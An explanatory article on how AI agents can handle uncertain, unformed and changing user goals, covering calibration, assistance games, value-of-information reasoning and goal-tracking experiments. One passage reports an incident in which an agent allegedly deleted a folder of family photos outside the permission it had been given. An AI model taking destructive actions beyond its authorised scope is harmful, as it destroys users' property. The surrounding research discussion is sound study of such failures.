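# Epistemic humility in AI agents: acting when a person's goals are uncertain and changing

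## What it means for an agent to be uncertain about a goal

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for a person by taking actions, such as opening files, running commands, sending messages and buying things. Today's agents are usually built around a large language model. People give them tasks in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. Epistemic humility here means treating one's view of what the person wants as possibly wrong or incomplete, and acting accordingly. The idea comes from philosophy and psychology, and computer scientists have taken it up because agents now do work that has consequences for people.

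A person who tells an agent to "tidy up my photos folder" may want it to sort the files into subfolders or to delete the duplicates. An agent that picks the wrong reading will either leave the job half done or delete pictures she meant to keep. The request is realistic. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, advertises tidying a cluttered desktop as a job for its Cowork agent. It lists rules on what to keep, archive or delete as "optional context", which many people will leave out.

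A person's goal is what she wants from a task, including limits she cares about but may not have mentioned, such as never losing a picture of her children.

### Unstated, unformed and changing goals

A person may know that she wants duplicates removed but not have said so. Her goal is then unstated, and she could express it if the agent asked.

A person's goal may also be unformed. She may have opened a folder, seen nine thousand files and felt that something ought to be done about them. If the agent asks whether she prefers folders by year or by event, she can't answer because she has no preference yet, though she might recognise the right arrangement on seeing it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), whose *DiscoverLLM* method trains language models to help people find out what they want, point out that most work on clarifying questions assumes that the person has a well-defined intent and just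 hasn't stated it.

A goal changes when she revises or replaces it during the task. For example, she asks the agent to sort her files, sees that two thousand of them are old screenshots, and decides she would rather delete those. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent to "buy cake ingredients", then specifies a vanilla cake for twelve, rules out dairy after a clarifying question, and later names some preferred brands. From the conversation alone, an agent could not tell whether the shopper had meant to avoid dairy all along or thought of it only when the question came up. The three kinds of unclear goal can look identical to an agent, and a single request can contain all of them.

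Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, distinguish in much the same way between goals that a person has not expressed and goals that are still indeterminate. They add a case in which any reasonable choice will do, so the agent has no need to inquire. The person with the photos folder probably does not care whether a subfolder reads "2019-06" or "June 2019". Ram and colleagues trace this to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who observed that people commit to an end without settling every detail of how to reach it. On their account, a person has an unformed goal, rather than being indifferent, if she would reject some of the options once she saw them. They also borrow Bratman's distinction between a desire, which a person weighs against other desires, and an intention, which settles what she will do. "I suppose some of these could go" expresses at most a desire, and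 an agent that treats it as a decision to delete has mistaken a desire for an intention.

### Goals, facts and permission

An agent that knows she wants the duplicates removed may still be uncertain about facts. It may not know which files are duplicates, since two pictures with the same name can differ and an edited copy can sit beside its original. It can settle this by looking at the files. Even if it knows what she wants and which files are copies, it may be uncertain about permission, meaning whether it may delete anything without checking with her first.

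Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, offer a way to tell doubt about the goal from doubt about the facts. Their method has a language model propose several plausible readings of the goal, and for each reading it spreads probabilities over the agent's possible next actions. The total uncertainty about the next action then splits into two parts:

H(a) = I(a; G) + H(a | G)

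Here *a* is the next action and *G* is the reading of the goal. H is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, and H(a | G) is the average entropy that remains once the reading is fixed. I is mutual information, which here measures how much the next action depends on the reading. If I is high, the agent should ask the user. If I is low but H(a | G) is high, the agent should check the world.

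In the photos folder example, suppose sorting and deleting are equally likely readings. If sorting means the agent will certainly create folders next, and deleting means it will certainly delete a particular file, the uncertainty about the next action is one bit. All of it comes from disagreement between the readings, so the agent should ask. If deletion is clearly the goal but the agent cannot tell which of two files is the copy, the uncertainty is again one bit, but it all lies within a single reading, so asking about her goal would not remove it. If both readings begin with listing the folder's contents, the uncertainty about the next action is zero, and the agent can list the files and put off the question.

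Uncertainty about a goal affects what an agent should do only when different interpretations of the goal call for different actions. But the measure doesn't account for stakes. It assigns one bit to 50/50 uncertainty between two naming schemes, the same as it assigns to 50/50 uncertainty between sorting and deleting.

Li and colleagues call the disagreement "aleatoric" and the remainder "epistemic", both old terms from statistics. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, found that popular definitions of these terms contradict one another and lose their meaning once an agent can talk to its user. It is therefore safer to classify an uncertainty by what would resolve it.

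*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) distinguishes whether an action follows the rules from whether it does what the user wanted. A program can often check the first mechanically, for example against a spending limit or a list of permitted files. The scope of a task, meaning the actions a person has authorised for it, can be narrower or broader than the goal requires. If the owner of the photos wants the duplicates gone but expects to approve the list first, deleting them immediately serves her goal but is out of scope. If she has ticked a box that allows all file operations but wants every picture kept, deleting one is in scope but goes against her goal.

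*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that nobody can list in advance every permission an open-ended task will need, and that whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a project directory depends on how that user works. When no rule covers an action, whether the agent has permission depends on what the user wants.

A real case involved almost the same request. *Incident 1441* in the AI Incident Database, dated February 2026, records the venture capitalist Nick Davidov's allegation that Claude Cowork deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photos after he asked it to organise his wife's desktop. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the permission to delete was for temporary Office files. In a message quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, the agent said the script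 had run a delete command on what it took for a separate, empty folder. Because of this factual error, the agent deleted files it had no permission to delete. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent had misread the goal, so asking about the goal would probably not have saved the photos, but looking inside the folder would have.

### Belief and calibration

An agent's belief, in the technical sense, is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible goals. When it hears the photos request, it might give 80% to sorting and 20% to deleting duplicates. If the person then says her disk is nearly full, the agent should shift some probability from sorting to deleting duplicates. The list of goals may also be incomplete. She may want an album to share with her mother, and an agent that has divided all 100% between sorting and deleting duplicates has given that goal no probability. Ma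 and colleagues therefore let the set of candidate goals grow and shrink as the conversation goes on.

We can define an agent's uncertainty about a goal by what the agent does, without taking a view about machine minds. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, likewise define the agents they discuss by what those agents do, and set aside the dispute over whether an AI system can hold justified beliefs as people do.

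An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 readings of a goal that it held at 80% confidence, about 80 should prove right. If only 60 do, the agent is overconfident and will sometimes delete when it should have asked. If 95 do, it is underconfident and will ask people about things they had already made clear. Bhatia and Neuman warn that a system that stops too often to ask for confirmation teaches its users to approve requests without reading them.

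*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) applies expected calibration error, a common summary measure of calibration, to agents' predictions of whether they will complete a task. The measure groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If half of an agent's predictions have 80% confidence and the other half 60%, and the agent completes 60% of the tasks in each half, the gaps are 20 points and zero, so the error is 10 points.

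An agent can have a low calibration error without understanding what any particular person wants. If 80% of people who say "tidy up" mean sorting, an agent that always assigns sorting a probability of 80% is perfectly calibrated, even if it ignores everything else the person says.

It is also hard to say whether an agent was right about a goal. Bhatia and Neuman argue that intent, unlike keeping to a budget, can't be checked afterwards, because it is in the user's head and later feedback measures what people will tolerate more than what they meant. This seems a little too strong for unstated goals. A person who says "no, I meant the duplicates" has given decent evidence, and a researcher who designs a test can write the goal down in advance. For unformed goals, the problem is worse than they suggest, because when the agent settled on 80%, there was not yet any fact for that number to match.

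### From intellectual humility to epistemic humility

Psychologists have studied a similar trait in people, which they call intellectual humility. *Predictors and consequences of intellectual humility* (2022), a review of that research, finds that the trait's many definitions share one element, the ability to recognise the limits of one's own beliefs and knowledge. Philosophers agree less about what humility is. Levy (2023), in *Too humble for words*, surveys accounts that define it as fitting one's confidence to the evidence, as owning one's limitations, or as mainly respect for other people as thinkers.

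Levy argues that people can have too much humility. Most people's support for vaccination rightly rests on what experts say. When they discover that they cannot explain how vaccines work, they may become less confident, even though their own understanding was never what justified the belief. Levy writes about people, but an agent can make the same mistake. If the owner of the photos has said plainly that she wants the duplicates deleted, her word is excellent evidence of her goal. An agent that hesitates because it cannot see why she wants this is missing information it does not need to know what her goal is. This is why the definition of epistemic humility includes acting accordingly. When the evidence about the goal is good and the action is within scope, a humble agent should proceed.

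Some writers on AI use the term for much more than reading a request correctly. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which is about human flourishing, argues that systems should represent uncertainty, make trade-offs visible and invite reflection, because people often misjudge what will make them better off.

*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) defines epistemic humility in agents as the willingness to recognise, act on and communicate uncertainty during a task. It scores the three behaviours separately because an agent can manage one and fail at another. The paper covers conflicting evidence about facts, not ambiguous instructions, but the same separation applies to goals. An agent might think it almost equally likely that a person wants files sorted or deleted, then start deleting without mentioning its doubt. It might write "I'm not certain you want these removed" and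 remove them in the same step. It might sensibly move suspected duplicates into a holding folder but never tell the person it was unsure. Or it might end every message with a line about possible misunderstandings, however certain it is, so that the line carries no information about its uncertainty.

Designers can build an agent so that the uncertainty it reports affects what it does. In Matsnev's method, the agent reports two numbers at every step, one for its confidence that the action will advance the task and one for how much the request leaves unspecified. When the second number reaches a set threshold, the program replaces the planned action with a question. This guarantees that the agent acts on the doubt it reports, but not that the reported number reflects the evidence.

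### Why the problem is sharper for agents

When a chatbot misreads a question, it gives a bad answer, and the person reading it can say so. Much of the research on uncertainty developed around exchanges like this. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) complain in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most of this research still concerns single questions and answers.

An agent may take dozens of steps between one message and the next. If each of 20 steps had an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 were right would be about 67%. A misread goal is worse than this calculation suggests, because the errors are not independent. The agent can carry out all 20 steps flawlessly based on the wrong reading, and no single step need look like a failure. The person also may not be watching. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models someone who runs several agents at once and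 is only intermittently available, so a question may wait some time while the agent continues with work that does not depend on the answer.

An agent also cannot undo some of its steps. *Humility by Design*, Schmidt Sciences' profile of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who worked on the cake-shopping example, describes a hypothetical assistant that emails sensitive information or pays a fraudulent invoice before its user notices. Davidov's agent deleted the photos through the command line, which bypassed the computer's trash folder. He recovered them only because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

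Researchers differ over what an agent should do when it is uncertain about a person's goal. The oldest approach assumes the person already has a goal, which the agent should infer from her words and behaviour, asking when the answer is worth the interruption. Others also assign probabilities to possible goals but expect the goal to change, so they would have the agent revise its list of candidates throughout the task. Researchers who study writing and design argue that the person often has no goal yet, and that the agent should help her form one by showing her possibilities. A more practical approach is for the agent to act immediately on the most likely interpretation and make the result easy for her to correct. On the most cautious view, the agent should stay within what she has authorised and prefer steps it can undo, however confident it is about what she wants.

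## The goal exists and the agent should infer it

Designers of AI systems have usually given a machine a fixed objective and left it to find the best way to achieve it. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, and their former student Dylan Hadfield-Menell object that people are bad at stating objectives. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. It can earn the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

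In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell proposes three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

The objective of an agent built this way is whatever the user actually wants, and a request such as "tidy up my photos folder" is evidence of what that is. The agent also learns from which files she opens, which ones she moves by hand and when she tells it to stop. This design is attractive because one calculation covers a lot of behaviour that designers would otherwise have to write rules for. Because the agent is uncertain of its objective, it can estimate how useful an answer to a question would be, put off a drastic step until it knows more, and learn from being corrected, whereas an agent certain of its objective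 would gain nothing by asking about it. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell argues that uncertainty about the objective also makes machines more controllable and deferential, a claim other researchers dispute.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the usual way of training assistants, in which people rate a model's responses and training makes highly rated ones more likely. Raters judge one response at a time, which discourages clarifying questions because their benefits come only later. A response that fools the rater also scores as well as one that helps. The assistant would gain no reward from fooling the person if its reward depended instead on what she wants.

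### The assistance game

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an assistant share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied an early version. At the start of each task, the person picks a goal from a finite list, such as reaching a particular folder. The assistant sees all her actions but not her goal. The model treats the person as part of the environment, with fixed habits that may not be sensible.

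Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a player in her own right, and called the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. (Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works out what reward someone is pursuing from how she behaves.) Their game has these parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world, such as which files sit in which folders
- *Aᴴ* and *Aᴿ*, the actions open to the person and to the assistant
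- *T*, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- *Θ*, the possible values of a hidden parameter *θ*, which encodes what the person wants and which only she observes
- *R*(*s*, *aᴴ*, *aᴿ*; *θ*), the reward, which both of them receive
- *P₀*, the probabilities of the starting states and of the values of *θ*, which both of them know
- *γ*, a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards

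Chance picks a starting state and a value of *θ*. At each step both players act, see what the other did and collect the same reward, and the world moves to a new state. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected value of the discounted sum

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the second, and so on. Nothing in the definition tells the assistant to learn or the person to teach. They have reason to do both because they are paid together.

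Because *θ* is the only private fact in this game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can prove that the game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, since each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. The number of hidden states in the planning problem is the number of world states times the number of possible goals. They also show that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about *θ*. An assistant that is 80% sure the owner wants sorting therefore doesn't need to remember how it reached that belief. It can compare actions by their immediate reward and by the belief they are likely to leave it with. Asking a question is then an ordinary action that changes the belief but not the folder.

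Planning over beliefs is still hard. Fern and colleagues prove that even their simpler version is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect no efficient method to solve every case. They get a better result for a restricted problem, in which the assistant can only offer help that the person takes when it suits her, and unhelpful offers carry no penalty. In that case, a simple assistant that looks one step ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. Its expected loss is at most the entropy of the goal probabilities. With eight equally likely folders, the entropy is three bits, so the assistant misses at most three useful offers on average. Their more general assistant, which predicted the folder a computer user was heading for and offered shortcuts to it, compared favourably with a program that other researchers had written for the purpose. The restricted problem doesn't cover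 an agent that can delete photos, because its mistakes can do more harm than a wrong shortcut.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the owner of the photos wants either sorting or the duplicates deleted, and the agent's actions have these payoffs:

| | She wants sorting | She wants duplicates deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sorts | 10 | 2 |
| Agent deletes | −40 | 10 |

Sorting by mistake still does a little good, while the −40 reflects the pictures she could lose.

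The agent starts with a 70% probability that she wants sorting. Sorting is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and deleting is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 40 = −25. If the agent asks and she answers truthfully, it will do the right thing and get 10 either way. The best it can do without asking is 7.6, so asking is worth 2.4. If interrupting her reduces the payoff by less than 2.4, the agent should ask.

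Before it does, she drags a file into a subfolder called "Summer". Suppose someone who wants sorting is three times as likely to do this as someone who wants duplicates deleted. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that she wants sorting by three, from 7:3 to 21:3, which is a probability of 87.5%. Sorting is now worth 9.0 and asking only 1.0. If being asked a question subtracts 2 from the value to her, the agent should have asked before she moved the file but should now start sorting without asking.

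Now suppose the agent is 90% sure she wants the duplicates deleted. Deleting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, compared with 2.8 for sorting, and asking is worth 5. Asking is worth twice as much to this agent as to the one at 70%, even though this agent is more confident. With these payoffs, the value of asking peaks at 6.9, when the agent is about 86% sure that she wants deletion and the two actions are equally attractive. Asking is worth as little to an agent that is 98% sure she wants deletion as to one that is 87.5% sure she wants sorting.

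A popular alternative is to ask the question that reduces uncertainty most. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores clarifying questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, and aims to ask only when this also improves the agent's later actions. In the photos example, ranking questions by uncertainty alone gives the wrong order. The agent that is 70% sure about sorting has 0.88 bits of uncertainty and the agent that is 90% sure about deletion has only 0.47, yet the second would gain far more from an answer.

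*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds the payoff calculation into language-model agents. Nobody can list every goal a person might express in words, so the paper's method, REVOIR, has a language model propose a few interpretations and score how well each fits the conversation. For each candidate question, the model simulates the user's answer under each interpretation, updates its belief about the goal and estimates how well the agent could then act. The agent asks only if that estimate, minus a penalty for the exchange, is higher than the estimate for acting now.

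They tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has unspoken preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had other users' preferences as examples. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain gave answers almost as good but needed more questions. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, so longer thinking was no substitute. REVOIR looks only one question ahead. All the users were simulated, so nobody yet knows how well it works with people who answer vaguely or change the subject.

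### People who know they are being watched

When the owner moved a file by hand, the agent treated the move as something she would have done anyway. But she might have moved it to show the agent what she wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think people will often do this, and a good assistant should expect it.

They illustrate the point with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple 1 − *θ*. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she considers only her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. Suppose the robot starts with every value of *θ* equally likely and assumes she is an expert working alone. It then learns only that *θ* is above 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips,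 which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she hardly cares which it makes, and it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a robot ignores this. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, so she puts her block at the side. The robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have done the same half the time, so her move favours the first shape by only two to one. If the robot initially gave the first shape a 20% probability, it now gives it 33%, so it puts the last block on top. If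 she had put her block on top instead, she would have spoiled the shape herself. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the first shape is below one third, no move of hers will get her that shape, however rational the robot assumes she is.

A robot that expects her to be informative interprets the same move differently. If she had wanted the second shape, she would have used the top, because that would have made her goal clear. Since she chose the side, the robot can be almost certain that she wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result in games where the person loses nothing by sending a clear signal.

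They acknowledge other researchers' objection that such a robot is more sensitive to mistakes about whether the person is trying to teach. They answer that it is also more responsive to what she does, which gives her more control whether or not the model is accurate. That answer works for the blocks, where her problem was a robot that did not respond to her. It is less reassuring for the photos, because if the owner absent-mindedly dragged one file into "Summer", an agent that took this for a deliberate lesson would become nearly certain on little evidence and stop asking.

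### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with ten or twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a much larger one in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (counting air). There are more than 10^400 possible houses, and the assistant can't see the plan she is following. Both earn a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

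Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. A simulated builder working alone finished 71% of the house in 200 block actions. The basic PPO assistant contributed nothing, and the builder did no better with it. The researchers think this is because an assistant that doesn't know the plan usually places blocks wrongly at first, so the clearest lesson it learns is to stop placing them. The best of several improved versions built 7% of the house.

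Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates inferring the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it has the rules and the score. An assistant lacks information about what the person will do next and how many points a block will earn, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. To predict the points, the network estimates which block is likely to belong at each position on the grid. The search tries an assistant action, draws a likely response from the person, scores the result by averaging over the possible houses, and repeats this further into the future. The network also suggests promising actions and estimates how well things will go from a given point.

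With the same simulated builder, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house, and the pair finished 80% of it. The builder's own actions fell from 200 to 158. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had already learned what the search contributed.

The team also had to choose a simulated person to train with. The usual choice in theory is someone who acts almost optimally, but models of this kind predicted real people's actions badly and built far too fast, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. The best results came from training with a model that imitated recordings of five real people and added some planning, so that it built at about human speed.

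Using that model, they compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict a builder's actions and acted when confident, like an autocomplete tool. The other had further training to imitate a human helper. Each saved the simulated builder about 5 of its 245 actions, while AssistanceZero saved about 65. The team did not compare AssistanceZero with full training on human ratings, which is hard to apply when a second player is acting.

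After a practice round, 16 people each built a house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to correction. When someone broke one or two blocks of a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks.

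This is good evidence that an agent can hold a useful belief over an enormous number of goals and act on it with real people. But the experiment gave every participant a complete and fixed goal, shown as a see-through blueprint of the house, and the owner of the photos may not have such a goal. The assistant also couldn't ask questions, because the game had no language. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to apply the method to chatbots, with messages as actions, one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task was done.

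### Learning to cooperate from scratch

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee, and it learned from thousands of simulated games before it worked with people. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a person and an assistant can achieve if they start with no shared understanding and learn as they go. In each of *T* rounds, the person has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive and see a reward between 0 and 1.

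They measure success by "assistance regret", which compares what the pair earned with what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned over the same rounds:

regret = α × (best total in hindsight) − (actual total)

With α at 1, this would require the best pair of strategies, which is hard to find because there are so many. If there are ten possible preferences, and the person and the assistant have ten actions each, there are 10^20 pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make the problem manageable by treating the assistant's strategy as a menu. Each item pairs one of the person's actions with the assistant's response, and she picks whichever item suits her preference that day. Adding an item helps less when the menu is already long, and efficient algorithms for problems with such diminishing returns guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total. The paper also proves that no efficient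 algorithm can guarantee more, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

Measured against that 63%, the pair's regret over *T* rounds grows at most in proportion to *T* to the power 3/4, apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,000 points, or a tenth of a point per round, ignoring constants that depend on the number of actions. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person signal a new strategy through a string of actions, the power drops to 1/2 and the bound to about a hundredth of a point per round. In the proof, the person changes her strategy rarely while the assistant adapts quickly.

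The result removes the original game's assumptions that the assistant has prior probabilities over goals and that the person's preference stays the same from round to round. The assistant also needs to know very little about the person, but only because she follows an algorithm that works out what an ideal pair would do and plays her half of it. Real people won't do that. The assistant must also see the true reward after every round, but the owner of a photos folder may not notice for months that a picture is missing. Finally, the sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if preferences can respond to earlier rounds, there are basic limits on what any assistant can learn, so the guarantee does not cover help that changes what the person wants.

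### What critics dispute

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe *θ* as "static", and in the model of Fern and colleagues the goal stays the same until the task ends. Neither description fits the owner who sees two thousand screenshots and changes her mind. In both models, she also knows her goal from the start. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that inference from behaviour can fail when people are still learning what they like. They study a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly among options while she learns how rewarding each one is. This relaxes the assumption, but there is still a fact about how much each option will please her, and there may be no such fact for someone whose goal is unformed.

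The prior is also easy to criticize. The photos example began at 70% for sorting, and the theory doesn't explain how to choose that number. Fern and colleagues concede that an assistant will usually lack accurate information about both the probabilities of the goals and the person's habits, so they have it learn both by watching. A goal missing from the list is a worse problem. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior probability by the likelihood of what the person does, so if the album for her mother starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever she does. Having a language model propose new readings as the conversation goes on, as REVOIR can, makes this less likely, but the model may still miss the right one.

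The objection with the most evidence behind it is that the agent's model of how people act may be wrong. The agent's belief that the owner wanted sorting rose to 87.5% because it assumed that someone who wanted sorting was three times as likely to move a file by hand as someone who didn't. Suppose instead that the owner moves her favourite files to save them before a clear-out, so the true ratio is reversed. The probability of sorting should then have fallen to 44%, and asking would have been worth 4.5. The agent calculates a value of 1.0 and doesn't ask. The same weakness appeared on a larger scale in the Minecraft experiments, where the standard assumption that people act near-optimally produced the worst assistants.

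Some researchers prefer not to infer goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) argues that inferring intentions is difficult in complex settings, and instead trains assistants to increase how much a person's own actions affect what happens. This worked better than earlier methods on simple benchmarks and scaled up to a cooperative cooking game. But to decide whether to delete the duplicates, an agent that only increases her influence still needs some idea of what she wants.

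Hadfield-Menell has responded to much of this criticism by limiting what he claims for assistance games. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, he called them "first and foremost" a tool for analysis, which lets researchers state their assumptions about people and machines and see what follows. He said that the real game involves many people and rewards that change over time, and that the theory doesn't explain how to build a system to play it. He also doubted that current methods could track uncertainty about objectives well enough for very advanced AI, though he expected real benefits in nearer-term systems.

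This is a fair defence of the theory. The photos example shows why a confident agent may still need to ask, whatever the exact payoffs, as long as one mistake is much worse than the other. The defence is less useful to anyone who builds the calculation into a working agent, because the safety of the owner's pictures then depends on getting the 70%, the three-to-one ratio and the −40 roughly right.

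## Tracking goals that change during a task

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped devise the basic assistance game, has since worked with Ma and colleagues on a version that doesn't assume a fixed goal. They still want an agent to assign probabilities to possible goals and act on those probabilities. But they expect people to add, drop and refine goals during a task, like the shopper buying cake ingredients, and they don't think a designer can list all the possible goals in advance.

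An agent has to notice when a person's goal changes, even if it knows every possible goal. If the new goal isn't one it already knows, the agent also has to come up with that goal itself.

### Allowing for a change of mind

Suppose the agent working on the photos is 98% sure that the owner wants them sorted, and the only other possibility is that she wants duplicates deleted. She then deletes a file by hand, which is nine times as likely if she wants duplicates deleted. If goals never change, Bayes' rule turns odds of 49:1 in favour of sorting into 49:9, so the agent is now about 84% sure that she wants the photos sorted.

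Now suppose the agent allows a 5% chance at each step that her goal has been redrawn, with sorting and deleting equally likely in the redraw. Before it takes the deleted file into account, it lowers its belief in sorting to

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.956

The odds are then 0.956 to 0.044. Multiplying the second number by nine gives 0.956 to 0.396, which is a belief of about 71%. With the payoffs from the earlier photos example, asking her is now worth 2.3 for the agent that allows for change and 1.2 for the agent that rules it out. If interrupting her carries a penalty of 2, only the first agent should ask.

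The difference is larger when the agent has a lot of old evidence. After watching her sort for an hour, it might be 99.99% sure that she wants sorting. If it assumes that goals never change, she has to delete five files before it considers deletion more likely. If it allows for change, two are enough, because the 5% allowance keeps its belief in sorting at or below 97.5% at the start of each step.

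However, the agent also raises more false alarms. The owner may have deleted one blurred picture and still want everything sorted, so the question wastes her time. The agent also loses confidence when it gets no new evidence. After 13 such steps, its belief in sorting falls from 98% to just under 75%, and it should interrupt her to check. A designer can avoid some of these questions by lowering the 5%, but the agent will then be slower to notice real changes. The right figure depends on how often people change their minds, which presumably varies a lot between people and tasks.

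People face the same problem when they watch each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, describe a woman walking down the street who stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to her next one. The paper compares models that allow for changing goals, and for subgoals on the way to a final one, with people's judgements about figures moving through mazes. People's inferences were approximately rational, and they could think about goals in more than one of these ways. An agent needs the same flexibility. If the owner stops sorting after one folder, she may have given up on sorting, or that folder may have been the only one she cared about.

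### A cooking partner who switches recipes

The update above is close to a method by the roboticists Jain and Argall, which combines the latest action with the chance that the goal has just changed. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues object that such methods rely on a short history and can't tell which earlier actions still matter. For example, someone who has chopped vegetables for a salad and then decides to make a stew can still use the vegetables.

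One robot cooks with a person who may switch recipes without telling it. It has 30 recipes, with many possible orders of steps for each. The robot keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each subset consistent with a single recipe, and adds every new action to all of them. When no subset fits any recipe, the robot concludes that the person has changed goals.

It then works out which past actions are still relevant. It drops the most specialised ones first, because a step that many recipes share is more likely to be useful for the new recipe. It stops when the remaining actions, together with the latest action, fit some recipe.

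The robot also chooses its own steps to find out the new goal. The robot and the person take turns, and neither can repeat a completed step, so the robot does the steps that many of the possible recipes need. This leaves the person with steps that only a few recipes need, and whichever one she takes narrows down the possibilities. Ghose and colleagues call these steps "differentiating actions". The robot plans three steps ahead to bring them about, while still doing work that is likely to be useful.

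The tests covered all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes, with simulated cooks who switched from one recipe to the other at a random point. The robot found the new goal sooner than Jain and Argall's method and two methods designed for fixed goals, and the robot and cook wasted fewer steps. This held even when the cook made a mistake on 10% of steps. When the cook kept to one recipe, the robot and Jain and Argall's method both stopped guessing wrongly about halfway through, so allowing for a switch did not seem to delay identifying the goal much here.

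In a demonstration with a physical robot, one of the researchers started making a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait. Both recipes use yogurt, so fetching it did not indicate which one she was making. The robot detected the change when she put the yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. Jain and Argall's method performed poorly until the last step. The demonstration was a single case study with a partner who knew the system, so most of the evidence comes from the simulations.

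The method suits places where people can't easily talk, such as a noisy building site, since an agent with a chat window can ask the person what she wants. The robot needs a complete list of possible goals. If the person decides to make something that isn't among the 30 recipes, the robot can at best work out that she has stopped making the previous recipe.

### Goals that nobody listed

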